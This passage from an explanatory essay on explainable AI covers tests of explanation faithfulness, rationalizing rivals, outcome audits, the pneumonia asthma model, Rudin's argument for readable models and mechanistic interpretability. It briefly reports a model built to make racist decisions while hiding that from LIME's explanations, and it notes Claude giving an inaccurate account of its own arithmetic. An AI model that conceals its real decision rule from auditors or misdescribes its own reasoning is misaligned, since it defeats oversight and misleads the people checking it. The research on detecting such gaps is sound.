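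As with Shapley values, the removed features have to be replaced with something. Covering the dog in a photograph with gray squares may change the output just because the network wasn't trained on pictures like that. Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by removing the pixels ranked as important from all the training pictures and training a new network on the altered pictures. Several popular methods were no better at finding important pixels than random selection. But the new network may have learned to rely on different pixels, so this test measures how much information the removed pixels held more than whether the original network used them.

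The test can also be circular, because LIME and Shapley values are themselves calculated by removing features. A method that fills in missing values from a particular comparison group has an advantage in a test that uses the same group, and using another group might change the ranking of the methods.

### Predicting other decisions

In a simulatability test, people see an explanation and then predict what the model will do. Chen and colleagues describe versions in which people guess the output for a new case, work out how the output would change if one fact were different, or identify the features that matter most. To show that the explanation helped, the experimenter has to compare their answers with those of people who saw the same cases without it.

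Someone who predicts the model's decisions better after reading an explanation has probably learned something true about how the model behaves. An applicant who plans to reapply needs that knowledge. Unlike the scrambling and deletion tests, this test also penalizes explanations that nobody can follow.

An explanation may correctly describe what a model decides but be wrong about how it decides. Suppose a model refuses people with low incomes, and most people in one neighborhood have low incomes. The explanation that it refuses people from that neighborhood could help readers predict most of its decisions. To catch the mistake, a test would need to include high-income people from that neighborhood and low-income people from elsewhere.

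Two simpler problems can inflate the score. An explanation can give away the answer. For example, readers who have to guess whether a bank approved a loan application can do so easily if the explanation is "this strong application shows reliable repayment". Readers can also score well by assuming that the model's answer matches their own, which will often be true of a good model. Including cases where the model made a mistake helps with the second problem, because readers can't predict those mistakes from knowing the right answer.

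People who can predict a model's output well don't always make good decisions with it. In the apartment-pricing experiments, people who saw a short formula could predict the model's prices well but sometimes corrected its worst mistake less than people who saw no formula.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found that well-written explanations didn't help readers with either of two kinds of task. A model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use, and language models turned its Shapley values into short explanations. Earlier work had rated such explanations highly for quality. The readers were also language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for non-experts.

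In the first task, the readers guessed which of four ranges each prediction's error fell into. They were right 41.7% of the time when they had the model's inputs, the Shapley values and statistics on its past accuracy. When they also had the written explanation, they were right 39.2% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Across five experiments with 2,730 judgments, explanations never improved accuracy. They increased confidence, and judging by a comparison with placebo text, the mere presence of an explanation caused the increase. When the inputs were unlike the training data, explanations seemed to make the readers less likely to flag a prediction as unreliable.

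The written explanations only restated numbers that the readers in the first task already had, so the lack of improvement isn't very surprising. Most of the increase in confidence in that task came from the numbers. Language models may also respond to an explanation differently from people, particularly people who couldn't have understood the Shapley values on their own.

### Planting a reason

All these tests are easier to interpret when researchers already know what the model relies on, and they can arrange this by training it to rely on something they chose. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier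 and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

This is a success for a per-decision explanation, and it shows that readers' reactions can be useful when the explanation is faithful. But snow is easy to see and to recognize as a wrong reason. In *Post hoc Explanations May be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) planted various misleading signals and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone who didn't know what to look for. The methods were ineffective, especially when the signal was something like a blurred background, which can't be marked on a heat map. Some attribution methods also made models appear to rely on a planted signal when they didn't.

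A method that finds planted reasons can still miss one that a developer has deliberately hidden. Zhou and Joachims mention a model that other researchers built to make racist decisions while LIME's explanations cited innocuous features. This worked because LIME runs the model on altered copies of a case, which look different from real cases.

For language models, the invented preferences of characters such as Macbeth served the same purpose. The researchers also measured the weights the models actually used. Every test of this kind needs such a check, because a model may get the right answers without using the planted reason.

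Passing a test with a planted reason shows that a method can find one kind of reason in one kind of model. Researchers usually plant simple, strong reasons so they can be sure the model uses them, but a bank's model may combine dozens of weak influences.

### Defending the opposite decision

People can often justify either of two opposite decisions, so it is worth checking whether an explainer can do the same. To do this, a bank could:

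1. Take a set of real applications and the explanations that went with the decisions.
2. Have the same explainer account for the opposite decision in each case, as though the model had made it.
3. Remove any wording that reveals which decision was the real one.
4. Give both explanations to readers, or to an automatic check, and count how often they pick the one for the real decision.

A score near 50% would mean that the explanations carry almost no information about what the model decided. The husky and flute heat maps would score badly because they were nearly identical. The ChatGPT explanations in the Eurovision experiment would probably score badly too, since ChatGPT could write about either outcome and had no connection to the predictions. Only one of the 23 participants who commented on how plausible those explanations were noticed that they contradicted each other, though this was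 harder to notice because each person saw only one explanation per song.

A high score is harder to interpret. If the bank makes sensible decisions, readers may pick the right explanation because the application was obviously strong, even if they can't tell whether its reasons are true. The set should therefore include surprising decisions and mistakes. Even then, an explainer can pass by giving good arguments for whatever the model tends to decide, so the test is better at detecting empty explanations than at confirming faithful ones.

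Showing both sides can also help people who must decide for themselves. In a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, 50 people saw the words that supported the AI's verdict on a beer review, and another 50 also saw the words that counted against it. The second group was less inclined to follow the AI when it was wrong, perhaps because people who saw only a favorable opening highlighted could miss an unfavorable ending. But highlighting one side gave better results overall. In the main study, showing both sides only when the AI was unsure did not significantly improve results.

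Debates have worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about stories they hadn't read. They were right 74% of the time when a single expert argued for one answer, which was correct half the time, and 84% of the time when two experts argued for different answers. The experts could answer each other's points, which isn't possible with two sets of highlighted words.

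Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, says decision-support tools should show the evidence for and against each option a person is considering, without recommending one. He recommends this for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to think about. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, say that users of language models must decide whether to trust answers that come with no guarantee of being correct. For these users, arguments for a different answer might be a useful warning.

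These designs help people find the right answer, which is a different matter from finding out why a model gave the answer it did.

### Checking many explanations together

An applicant who sees only their own letter can't tell whether the bank gives the same reason to people it approves, but someone who collects all the letters can compare them. Similarly, asking a language model a question and then its reverse lets a tester compare the explanations it gives for the two answers.

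Zhou and Joachims tested how well such an audit would work against the computer program that had found a usable reason for either decision in 68% of cases. The program now had to choose a single reason for each defendant, and it tried to avoid contradictions. They measured the results in two ways:

consistency = average over all cases x of P(f(x′) = f(x)), with x′ drawn from C(x)

sufficiency = average over all cases x of P(f(x′) = f(x)), with x′ drawn from F(x)

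Here f(x) is the decision in case x. C(x) is the set of cases that received the same reason as x, and F(x) is the larger set of cases that the reason fits, even if they received a different one. Consistency is the average share of cases in C(x) that got the same decision as x, and sufficiency is the same average for F(x).

Suppose a bank tells eight applicants that it refused them because their accounts were less than two years old. If it never gives this reason to anyone it approves, consistency for these eight is 1. But 20 applicants had accounts that new, and the bank refused only 12 of them, so the reason's sufficiency is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6.

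Perfect consistency is easy to achieve. Whenever the program gave reasons only in favor of the decisions made, consistency was exactly 1, even when the decisions were random. Sufficiency is harder to manipulate, though a bank could raise it by giving each applicant a reason so specific that it fits nobody else. Zhou and Joachims therefore also counted how many people received a reason that no one else received.

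They then let the program use race as a reason, as an auditor with a suspicion might. These are the sufficiency scores when a reason could mention up to three facts:

| Decisions | Race not allowed as a reason | Race allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Original COMPAS | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Sorted by race | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An auditor who saw only the first column would have little reason to suspect the system that sorted people by race. Its score is slightly lower than COMPAS's, but no natural threshold separates 0.62 from 0.67. Even the decisions based on perfect knowledge of who would reoffend scored only 0.67, because no reason limited to three facts can fit everyone it covers. A low score could therefore come from dishonesty or from honest simplification.

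The second column is much more revealing. Allowing race raised the race-sorted system's score by 0.30 and the others' by at most 0.02. The program could also justify 99% of the race-sorted system's decisions, up from 88%. The auditor learns this by comparing two sets of possible reasons, which requires the decisions and the case records but not the decision-maker's own explanations.

More specific reasons could explain some of the race-sorted system's gain in sufficiency, but they don't seem to explain much of it. The share of people with a unique reason rose from 4.8% to 6.4% for that system. For COMPAS, it rose more, from 4.2% to 7.6%, yet sufficiency hardly increased.

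Bias in a real system would be harder to detect. This system ranked people by race alone, while a biased lender might give race a small weight among many other factors. An increase also wouldn't prove that the system used race directly, because it might use something closely correlated with race, such as neighborhood. The auditor also has to think of the right reason before testing it.

### A rival that only rationalizes

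Comparing an explanation with a rival is useful well beyond audits for racial bias. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) proposes this comparison as a general standard, though for language models that explain people's choices, such as accepting or refusing a gamble. Wang argues that correctly predicting a choice, or describing it in convincing psychological terms, does not show that a model has found its cause.

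Wang's rival account is that the system learns what someone chose and then writes a plausible reason for it. Suppose a language model's explanation is that a person refused a gamble because losses bother her more than equal gains please her. A system that only rationalizes could use textbook psychology to produce the same explanation for anyone who refused. To support the claim, researchers should test a prediction that follows from only one of the two accounts, for example by describing the same gamble so that a loss looks like a smaller gain. They could also tell the system that the person made the opposite choice and see whether the explanation changes to fit, or try the method on artificial decision-makers whose rules they know.

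If a rationalizer would do equally well on a test, passing it can't show that an explanation is more than a rationalization. This is true whether a person or a scoring model made the decision, so the standard carries over to machines.

A bank could compare its explanations with rival ones from a language model that is given the applicant's file and the decision, but has no access to the scoring model, and is asked for the most convincing reason it can write. The rival explanations would probably do well in a satisfaction survey, so a good survey result would not be evidence that the bank's own explanations are true. For example, an applicant might be rejected after four years and ten months in her job, when five years would have got her approved. The rival explanation might give her debt as the reason, whereas a faithful one would mention the five-year rule. The bank can change her time in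 the job to five years, run the scoring model again, and see which explanation predicted the result.

In some ways the standard is easier to meet for machines. A bank can rerun its model thousands of times, changing one fact and keeping everything else exactly the same, which is impossible with a person. Wang also has to worry that an explanation might be faithful to the language model's own computation and still be wrong about the person, whereas a bank explaining its own model's decision only has to get the model's process right.

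Wang's paper presents an argument rather than new experiments, and it deliberately sets no numerical threshold. Wang asks researchers to state what an explanation is supposed to identify, choose a test that fits that purpose, and limit their conclusions to the cases tested. A method that beats the rival on credit card applications might not do so on mortgages. The result also depends on how good the rival is. A bank could make its explanations look better by comparing them with a weak rival, so it would be better for an outside auditor to build the rival.

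## Whether to explain single decisions or study the whole model

A bank's explanation can come out best in such a comparison and still miss a serious fault in the model. It describes how the model handled one application, but the fault may lie in how the model treats people in general. The best-known example comes from medicine.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes why the most accurate models, neural networks, were never used on patients. On one dataset, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than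 to a random patient who survived.

Another, less accurate model in the project consisted of readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule, and they thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous, so these patients usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

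The rule was therefore correct for patients who received the usual care. But the predictions were meant to help decide who should get that care, and a hospital that followed this rule could have sent home some of the patients who needed it most. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that such a model suits a health insurer, who only needs to know what will happen, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

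The researchers could have corrected what the neural networks had learned about asthma, for example by retraining them without asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Perhaps pregnant women had also received especially aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also wrongly learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

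Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a newer kind of readable model. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from a few pairs of features:

score = baseline + sum of fⱼ(xⱼ) + sum of fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the patient's value for feature j, and the curve fⱼ shows how much each value raises or lowers the score. The functions fᵢⱼ do the same for pairs of features, such as age and cancer. The predicted risk of death is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−score)). The model has 56 of these terms, few enough for a doctor to look at all of them.

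Caruana and colleagues trained the readable model on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. It had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the readable model came close to matching them. It had learned the asthma pattern too, and its curves showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had missed both of these last two patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspected they had the same cause as the asthma pattern and recommended investigating before removing or redrawing the curves.

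### How one patient's explanation could hide the pattern

Suppose that asthma lowers a patient's score by 0.5, a number invented for this example. Without asthma, a woman with a score of −2.2 would have a predicted risk of about 10%. Asthma lowers her score to −2.7 and her predicted risk to about 6%. If the hospital admits only patients whose predicted risk is above 8%, it sends her home because she has asthma.

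Her doctor might receive a short explanation of this low score that lists her age, normal temperature and steady breathing. All three could have lowered the score more than asthma did, so the explanation would be faithful to the model but omit asthma because the list was short. Caruana and colleagues illustrate a second model, which predicts hospital readmission, with the six terms that raised each patient's risk the most, out of more than 4,000. A term that wrongly lowers the risk would be at the opposite end of that ranking.

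A complete list for this woman would include asthma, and an alert doctor might object. So a per-decision explanation can reveal the pattern, but only if it covers the right patient, is long enough and reaches someone with time to think about it. With the model's curves, one person needs to notice the problem once. The curves also drew attention to the heart-rate data, in which 91% of patients had a rate of zero and nobody had a rate between 40 and 120, because whoever entered the data had coded normal rates as zero. An explanation for one patient would be very unlikely to reveal this.

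Testing the explanation for faithfulness wouldn't have helped either. Someone who removed asthma from the woman's record and reran the model would correctly conclude that asthma had lowered her score. Testing the model's accuracy on new patients from the same hospitals also wouldn't have helped, since asthma patients there did die less often.

People who study a whole model can also be tempted to accept an explanation because it is plausible. The curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity or insurance, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. Someone could probably have found equally plausible reasons for jumps at 62 and 81. They also suggest training the model on another sample to see whether the later jump persists, which would be better evidence than any explanation of it.

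### Rudin's case for simple models

Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain unreadable ones afterwards. She also argues that complicated models are often no better than simple ones when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of previous arrests, although many people assume that readable models are less accurate.

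One of Rudin's examples is a complete model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the data from Broward County, this model was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A computer found the rules by making the following quantity as small as possible:

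share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The designer chooses λ. If it is 0.01, the computer adds a rule only when doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

With a model like this, people can understand both a single decision and the whole model. A man of 22 with two previous offenses can see which rule applied to him, and that his sex made no difference at his age. Because he can read all the rules, he can also see that the model treats men of 19 differently from women of 19, and he may well object to that.

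Simplicity also reduces mistakes in the inputs. If staff get 1% of the entries wrong on a 130-entry form, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Rudin reports that typing errors have sometimes determined bail decisions.

Rudin also argues that explanations of unreadable models must be wrong. An explanation that matched everything the original model computes would be equivalent to that model, and nobody would need the original. This argument applies to a second model meant to approximate the first for every input. If the approximation is wrong for 10% of people, nobody knows whether a given person is one of them. But the argument doesn't apply to every statement about a single decision. "Without the car loan, we would have approved you" can be exactly true even though it leaves out almost everything else about the model.

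Rudin's experience with New York's electrical grid suggests that readability can even improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, which exposed problems in the data that the team could fix.

Companies have little reason to sell a model that anyone could copy onto an index card. Rudin therefore proposes banning unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs equally well. A weaker proposal would only require sellers to report the accuracy of a readable alternative. The weaker rule seems easier to defend because it would test Rudin's claim in each field instead of assuming it is true.

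### The charge of fool's gold

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, agree with Rudin about explanation software, which they call "fool's gold". They have three complaints:

- Its explanations are not unique, so they are a poor guide to what an applicant should do next.
- They often fail to give the actual reasons for a decision. Babic and Cohen call the software "insincere-by-design".
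- They come after the fact, so they can't show whether anyone deserves blame. People usually judge one another partly by what moved them to act.

Unlike Rudin, they expect readable models to be less accurate in some cases, including in medicine, and they want institutions to acknowledge this trade-off openly. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, cites four studies that found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate. But the difference in accuracy may still be large for particular tasks. Babic and colleagues point out that simple models are hard to build for text and images. A bank that scores applications from a table of figures can probably use a short formula, but a hospital that reads x-rays by machine probably can't.

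The first complaint applies mainly to explanations that depend on which method is chosen. It applies much less to a counterfactual that the bank has checked by rerunning its model.

### Auditing by outcomes

Comparing a model's decisions over many cases is a way to study the whole model without reading it. Buijsman describes an argument by the philosopher Maya Krishnan that the distribution of outcomes is enough to identify bias, and that developers can correct bias in models they can't explain.

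Suppose a bank refuses 300 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women with similar finances. Each of the 400 women could receive a faithful explanation that mentions only her debts and the age of her accounts. Nobody reading one of these explanations would suspect that the bank refuses women more often, but counting the refusals in each group would show it.

The count wouldn't show what caused the difference. When ProPublica audited COMPAS, it fitted a linear model to the scores and found that race seemed to matter even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. If predicted risk falls steeply during a person's twenties and slowly afterwards, a straight line will fit badly, and because race is correlated with age in these data, it may make up for some of the error. ProPublica's model could then give race a weight even if COMPAS never used it.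 A difference in outcomes may be unjust whatever its cause, but someone who wants to remove it has to know the cause.

A dangerous model can also pass an outcome audit. Auditors who compared the pneumonia predictions with the hospital records would have found that patients with asthma survived as often as predicted. To see the danger, they would have needed to know how those patients had been treated.

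### What a person contesting a decision needs

Knowing that a model is fair and accurate overall doesn't help someone whose own file contains a mistake. Suppose a clerk types six missed payments instead of zero. The bank's formula could be public, simple and carefully audited, and the applicant would still get an unjust refusal. Only an explanation of her own case can show her which entries the bank used and whether correcting one would change the result.

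Buijsman surveys philosophers who think people are owed explanations for reasons like these. Some emphasize people's need to be able to speak up for themselves, and others emphasize their autonomy or the legitimacy of the institution that decides. These reasons still apply when the model gets more accurate. If a bank wrongly refuses only one applicant in a hundred, that applicant needs to contest the decision just as much as she would if it wrongly refused ten.

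Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that an explanation of a decision often doesn't have to describe the mechanism behind it. When a judge explains a lenient sentence by saying that the offender was remorseful, nobody expects a report on the judge's neurons. Zerilli draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer. One could try to predict its next move from its circuits, but it is far easier to treat it as a player that wants to win and knows the rules.

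Zerilli thinks an explanation is often good enough for judging whether a decision was justified if it refers to beliefs and aims, roughly as people do when explaining one another's actions, and matches how the system behaves. For example, "The bank's model treats recently opened accounts as a sign of risk" could meet both conditions, even though the network contains no such sentence.

An explanation can have the right form and still fail the second condition. "Your debt is too high" doesn't track the model's behavior if the model would refuse the applicant even with no debt. So Zerilli's argument doesn't support an explanation that merely sounds human. But an explanation can track behavior by naming something that is only correlated with the real cause, and that difference may matter a great deal to someone who suspects discrimination. Zerilli limits the argument to explanations meant to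 justify decisions and accepts that some cases call for deeper ones.

### Post-hoc explanations in medicine

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, by Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), accepts that explanation software only approximates what a model does, but argues that it can still be useful. Scientists learn from idealized models that are literally false, and patients rely on doctors whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a diagnosis.

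The best evidence for explaining single decisions is a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest x-rays with the help of an AI system. Radiologists who also saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the system's output. The group with heat maps was more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, so the maps didn't simply make them trust it more.

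A radiologist can look at the highlighted patch and judge whether it contains a lesion, so the heat map can be useful even if it describes the network badly. Most applicants refused by a bank have nothing like the x-ray to examine. The result supports explanations for experts who can check them against independent evidence, but extending it to banks' refusal letters would be risky.

Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. They acknowledge that other experiments found no benefit or even harm, and call for more research into when explanations help. They recommend combining explanations with information about how reliable the system is, what data it learned from and where it tends to fail. This fairly modest position is largely compatible with Rudin's criticism, since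 Rudin could accept that a heat map helped the radiologists and still deny that it explained the network.

### Asking for justification instead

Babic and colleagues would give up on explaining unreadable models and ask institutions to justify them. For an algorithm that decides who receives donated organs, they think the important question is whether the resulting distribution is morally acceptable, and knowing how the algorithm works doesn't answer it. In their hypothetical example, understanding a perfectly transparent algorithm would make people trust it less, because it allocates organs sensibly except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car.

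This shows that transparency isn't sufficient for trust. But it also supports transparency, because without it nobody would have known about the sports car, though an outcome audit might have revealed it if someone had recorded what patients drive.

Babic and Cohen also compare justification to legal appeals. An American appeals court asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound, not what actually motivated the judge. But other areas of law take the opposite approach. Babic and Cohen themselves cite *SEC v. Chenery*, a 1943 case in which the US Supreme Court held that courts may uphold a government agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted, even if the agency later thinks of a better reason.

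The Chenery rule would be better for the refused applicant. If the bank is allowed to replace its reason with a better one after she complains, she gains nothing by checking the first reason.

### The double-standard argument

Many of these defenses rest on a comparison with people. Zerilli classes both humans and deep neural networks as systems too complex for anyone to follow from input to output. Buijsman describes a similar argument by the philosopher Alex London. Doctors have long used treatments that work for reasons nobody understands, and people are not very good at explaining their own decisions, so London argues that it would be wrong to hold machines to a higher standard. If a hospital chose a less accurate system because it was easier to explain, some patients' illnesses would go undiagnosed.

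The psychological experiments support the premise. People who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had actually rejected would fail many of the tests that researchers set for explanation software. But people can give reasons that go unchecked partly because nobody can rerun their decisions the way a bank can rerun its model.

Institutions often check people's reasons when they can. Employers compare how managers treat different candidates, and courts let the other side question a witness. An odd prejudice also affects more people in a lending model than in a single loan officer, because the model assesses everyone who applies.

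London's argument shows that a hospital shouldn't have to give up a more accurate system just to get a readable one. It is a weak argument against requiring explanations to be true. Checking an explanation by rerunning the model doesn't change the model, so no patient misses a diagnosis as a result.

Buijsman questions whether a more accurate system reliably leads to better decisions, because people usually make the final decision. In one experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with advice from a system that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with a system that was 85% accurate did worse than those with one that was 75% accurate. The more accurate system seems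 to have made recruiters put in less effort.

Buijsman admits that current explanations typically don't fix this, and proposes giving AI a smaller role, so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to the system. For example, software might flag missing documents while a loan officer decides. But the officer's reasons may be no more faithful than those of the people with the swapped photographs, and the bank would have no model to rerun to check them.

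### Looking inside neural networks

Researchers can see how a model behaves by rerunning it, and they might learn why by inspecting its internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal representations and computations. If researchers could read a network's workings directly, they might get an account that is true of the whole model and explains each decision.

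Single artificial neurons are hard to read because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common theory is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity over many neurons, with only a few concepts active at a time. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller-purpose network that tries to recover these patterns. It rebuilds the first network's activity x as a sum:

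x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + a constant

Each d is a pattern, and each z is the strength of that pattern in the current text. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the strengths, so most strengths end up at zero. Researchers call the autoencoder's units *latents* and describe each one by looking at the text that activates it. One latent might respond to legal terminology and another to DNA sequences.

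Researchers use *circuit tracing* to find out how these parts produced a particular output. They replace some of the network's components with more readable substitutes, map which latents influenced which on one prompt, and then change some of those latents in the original network to see whether the output changes as the map predicts. Anthropic's researchers used this method to find the two paths by which Claude added 36 and 59. Circuit tracing explains one output by its mechanism, while a catalog of latents helps describe the whole network. The two can support each other, since tracing a single answer requires knowing what the parts do in general.

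### Readable parts in untrained networks

A researcher's description of a latent as "legal terminology", like a bank's explanation that "your debt is too high", may be easy to read without identifying anything important in the computation.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by applying sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights. They sampled 100 latents at a time and had another language model describe each one from the text that activated it. That model then used the description to identify which words would activate the latent. A high score means the description fits.

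In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A random network has learned nothing about language, so high scores can't show that a latent is part of a learned computation. The scores may instead reflect structure in the text, because a random network still produces different activity for "lawyer" and "river", and an autoencoder can find that difference.

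Heap and colleagues criticize the scores because they didn't reflect a real difference between trained and random networks. They don't conclude that latents from trained networks are meaningless. The random networks' latents mostly responded to one word or a few, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. The scores separated trained from random networks better in smaller models.

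Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or let its patterns move only a limited distance from a random start. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted their latents, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing particular facts in the model, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. The version with limited movement could still learn a good deal because each pattern could turn by up to 37 degrees, so its success doesn't mean that random patterns are as good as learned ones.

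Their other experiment avoids this difficulty by using artificial activity generated from 3,200 known patterns. About 20 patterns were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder reconstructed about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true patterns, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all patterns were equally common, the best type recovered 99.9%. An autoencoder can evidently recover the true patterns under favorable conditions, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that it has.

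### Several circuits for one behavior

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether one network could have several mechanistic explanations that all pass the field's tests. They trained a tiny network on XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accepting either.

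The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was possible to test every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might do the job alone. Eighty-five of these circuits computed XOR perfectly. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were doing, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for each. In this causal test, changing an intermediate step in the algorithm had to have the same effect as changing the matching neurons. Both algorithms passed, with a total of 159 different mappings onto the network. The number of explanations grew with network size and fell when the network had to learn several functions at once.

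A researcher who found only one of these circuits would have a readable, experimentally tested account but would not know that thousands of others existed. This resembles the loan refusal, for which three baselines gave three correct accounts. It is more troubling in one way, because many of these circuits are incompatible answers to the same question, whereas the three accounts answered different questions about the applicant.

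Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that an explanation only has to let people predict and control the network, so it may not matter that other explanations exist. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change a behavior, but less satisfying if the question is whether a bank's model used an applicant's sex, and one circuit includes sex while another doesn't. Another reply is that the tests are too lenient. A circuit that works alone may not be what the full network relies on, so researchers could also require that the parts they leave out make no difference.

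The networks were also tiny, and large language models may behave differently. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. That network still isn't a language model, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should have to show why.

Circuits found in larger models may also be unreliable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that using different but equivalent examples to find a circuit can produce a substantially different result, and that rewording prompts has a similar effect. It looks for circuits with guaranteed stability. A circuit that changes in these ways is a poor basis for any claim about how the network works, though a stable one could still be wrong. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms,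 and list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

Researchers who look inside a model still have to test their explanations, but they can test them better, by changing one internal part and observing the result. Looking inside can also expose a false explanation from another source, as it did when Claude described carrying the 1. But even a correct circuit would probably be too technical for the refused applicant to use. The bank would have to translate it into a sentence, and that sentence would need checking too.

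### Matching the account to the need

| Need | Account that serves it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant wants to know what would get her approved | A counterfactual, checked by rerunning the model on her file | Other changes that would be easier for her |
| An applicant suspects a mistake in her file | The entries used, and the result after correcting them | Faults in the model itself |
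| A doctor must decide whether to follow one prediction | Evidence about this patient that the doctor can check, plus the system's record on similar patients | Patterns like the one for asthma, if the list is short |
| A hospital must decide whether a model is safe to use | A readable model, reviewed by people who know how the data arose | Faults that no reviewer recognizes |
| A regulator suspects discrimination | Outcomes compared across many similar cases | The cause of a difference, and faults already present in the records |
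| The public asks whether an institution should use a system at all | A justification, with evidence of reliability and of who benefits and who is harmed | The real reason for any one decision |
| A developer wants to know how a neural network produced an odd output | Circuit tracing, confirmed by changing the parts it identifies | Other circuits that fit equally well |
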